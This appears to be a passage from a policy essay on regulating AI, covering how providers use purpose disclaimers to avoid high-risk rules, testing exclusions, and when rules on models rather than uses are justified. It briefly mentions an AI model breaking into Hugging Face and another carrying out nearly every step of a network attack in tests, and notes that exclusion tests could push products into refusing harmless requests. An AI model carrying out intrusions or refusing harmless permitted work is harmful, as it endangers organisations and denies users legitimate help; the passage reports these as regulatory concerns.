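Suppose two companies sell software that can grade exams, and each would have to spend €3 million to meet the rules for this high-risk use. Each customer pays €200. The first company sells a general chatbot. If it promotes the chatbot for grading, 100,000 teachers will buy it for that purpose, earning the company €20 million, or €17 million after compliance costs. If it excludes grading, 90,000 will still buy the chatbot for grading, and the company will earn €18 million with no compliance costs, so it excludes grading. The second company sells only a grading tool and will have no customers unless it names that purpose. If it does, it will have 20,000 customers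 and earn €1 million after compliance costs, so it declares the purpose and does the tests.

The regulator then examines the product that 20,000 teachers use for grading, but not the one that 90,000 use. A provider profits most from a disclaimer when people ignore it, because the provider keeps their business and still avoids examination.

Paragraph 12 helps if consistent exclusions drive customers away. In this example, if excluding grading lost the general company more than 15,000 of the 100,000 teachers, it would do better to declare grading as a use and test for it. But the Commission asks providers only to describe their limits clearly and consistently, not to enforce them. A company could remove every mention of grading from its material and still sell a chatbot that grades any exam a teacher pastes in.

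Regulators could deal with this by testing exclusions the way the FDA proposes to test a device's scope. They could give the chatbot several hundred exam papers and count how often it grades them. If it grades nearly all of them, the exclusion barely limits what the product does, and regulators could treat grading as an intended use. But to pass the test, providers would block some harmless requests, such as a pupil's request for comments on a practice essay. Regulators would therefore have to count wrongful refusals too, and reserve such tests for uses where mistakes do serious harm.

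A narrow declaration of purpose is a problem when the product can do almost anything. UpDoc's narrow declaration isn't an evasion, because the software fits it. The protocol restricts what the product can do.

### Regulating uses or regulating models

Wang and colleagues argue that lawmakers should regulate how people use AI and what results, not the models themselves. Rules for hiring, lending or legal advice each have a definite aim. General-purpose models have no aim in common, so a rule for all of them has to rely on shared technical features, such as size or the computing power used in training. Wang and colleagues expect such rules to apply broadly but have little substance.

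A technical threshold can also cover the wrong systems. One based on computing power might include a harmless climate model and miss a small program that spreads false news. It becomes outdated as developers get the same abilities from less computing power, and it encourages companies to design systems to avoid it.

Wang and colleagues cite European law on genetically modified crops, which targeted one technique, recombinant DNA. Seed producers turned to chemicals and radiation that cause random mutations. The resulting crops had similar commercial advantages but fell outside the rules, and they may be at least as risky as the crops the law covered.

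There is also a good case for rules on models, some of which Wang and colleagues set out themselves. A regulator can verify a threshold for computing power without studying every use. It can concentrate on a few developers and leave everyone else alone. Above all, it can act before anyone has been hurt, which matters when the harm would be irreversible. They therefore accept technical rules as a last resort, under three conditions:

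- Rules on uses are demonstrably impractical for the risk in question.
- The risk is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology or the way it is configured.
- The benefits of the technical rule outweigh the harm it does.

One of their candidates is a requirement that image generators have filters against fake intimate pictures of real people. A user can make such a picture immediately and cheaply, and others can spread it faster than anyone can remove it. They also discuss help with biological weapons, where punishing the user after an attack would be too late.

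Advanced hacking probably meets the conditions as well. Criminals who break into a power company are already breaking the law, so a rule on uses adds little. The risk is clearly severe and plausible, and AISI's results on Zero Energy link it to particular models. Whether the third condition is met depends on the rule. A duty to test and secure a model places little burden on defenders, while a ban on all models that can find software flaws would deprive them of a useful tool. A rule on uses would also not have covered the research model that broke into Hugging Face, because nobody outside OpenAI was using it.

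The objections to technical thresholds apply much more to computing power than to tested capability. A climate model can exceed a limit on training operations without being able to break into a network. The AI Act treats computing power as a first sign of high capability, and high capability as the reason for the duties. This seems sensible if regulators are willing to exempt a harmless model above the computing threshold and include a dangerous one below it.

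Wang and colleagues also want regulators to consider more than AI. They describe a "risk chain", the series of steps from an intention to a harm. For a biological weapon, someone has to turn an idea into genetic data, make a living organism from the data, grow and test it, and release it. An AI model may help a great deal with the early steps, but the later ones require materials, equipment and laboratory skill. Governments can therefore screen orders for dangerous materials and license the researchers who handle them. Neither measure depends on which model someone used or what purpose its provider stated.

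Such barriers are weaker against harms that need no physical materials. Breaking into a company's network takes little more than a computer, an internet connection and a capable model. If the model can carry out nearly every step, as GPT-6.2 Astra did on Zero Energy, the attack can be stopped mainly at the model or by the company's own defenses.
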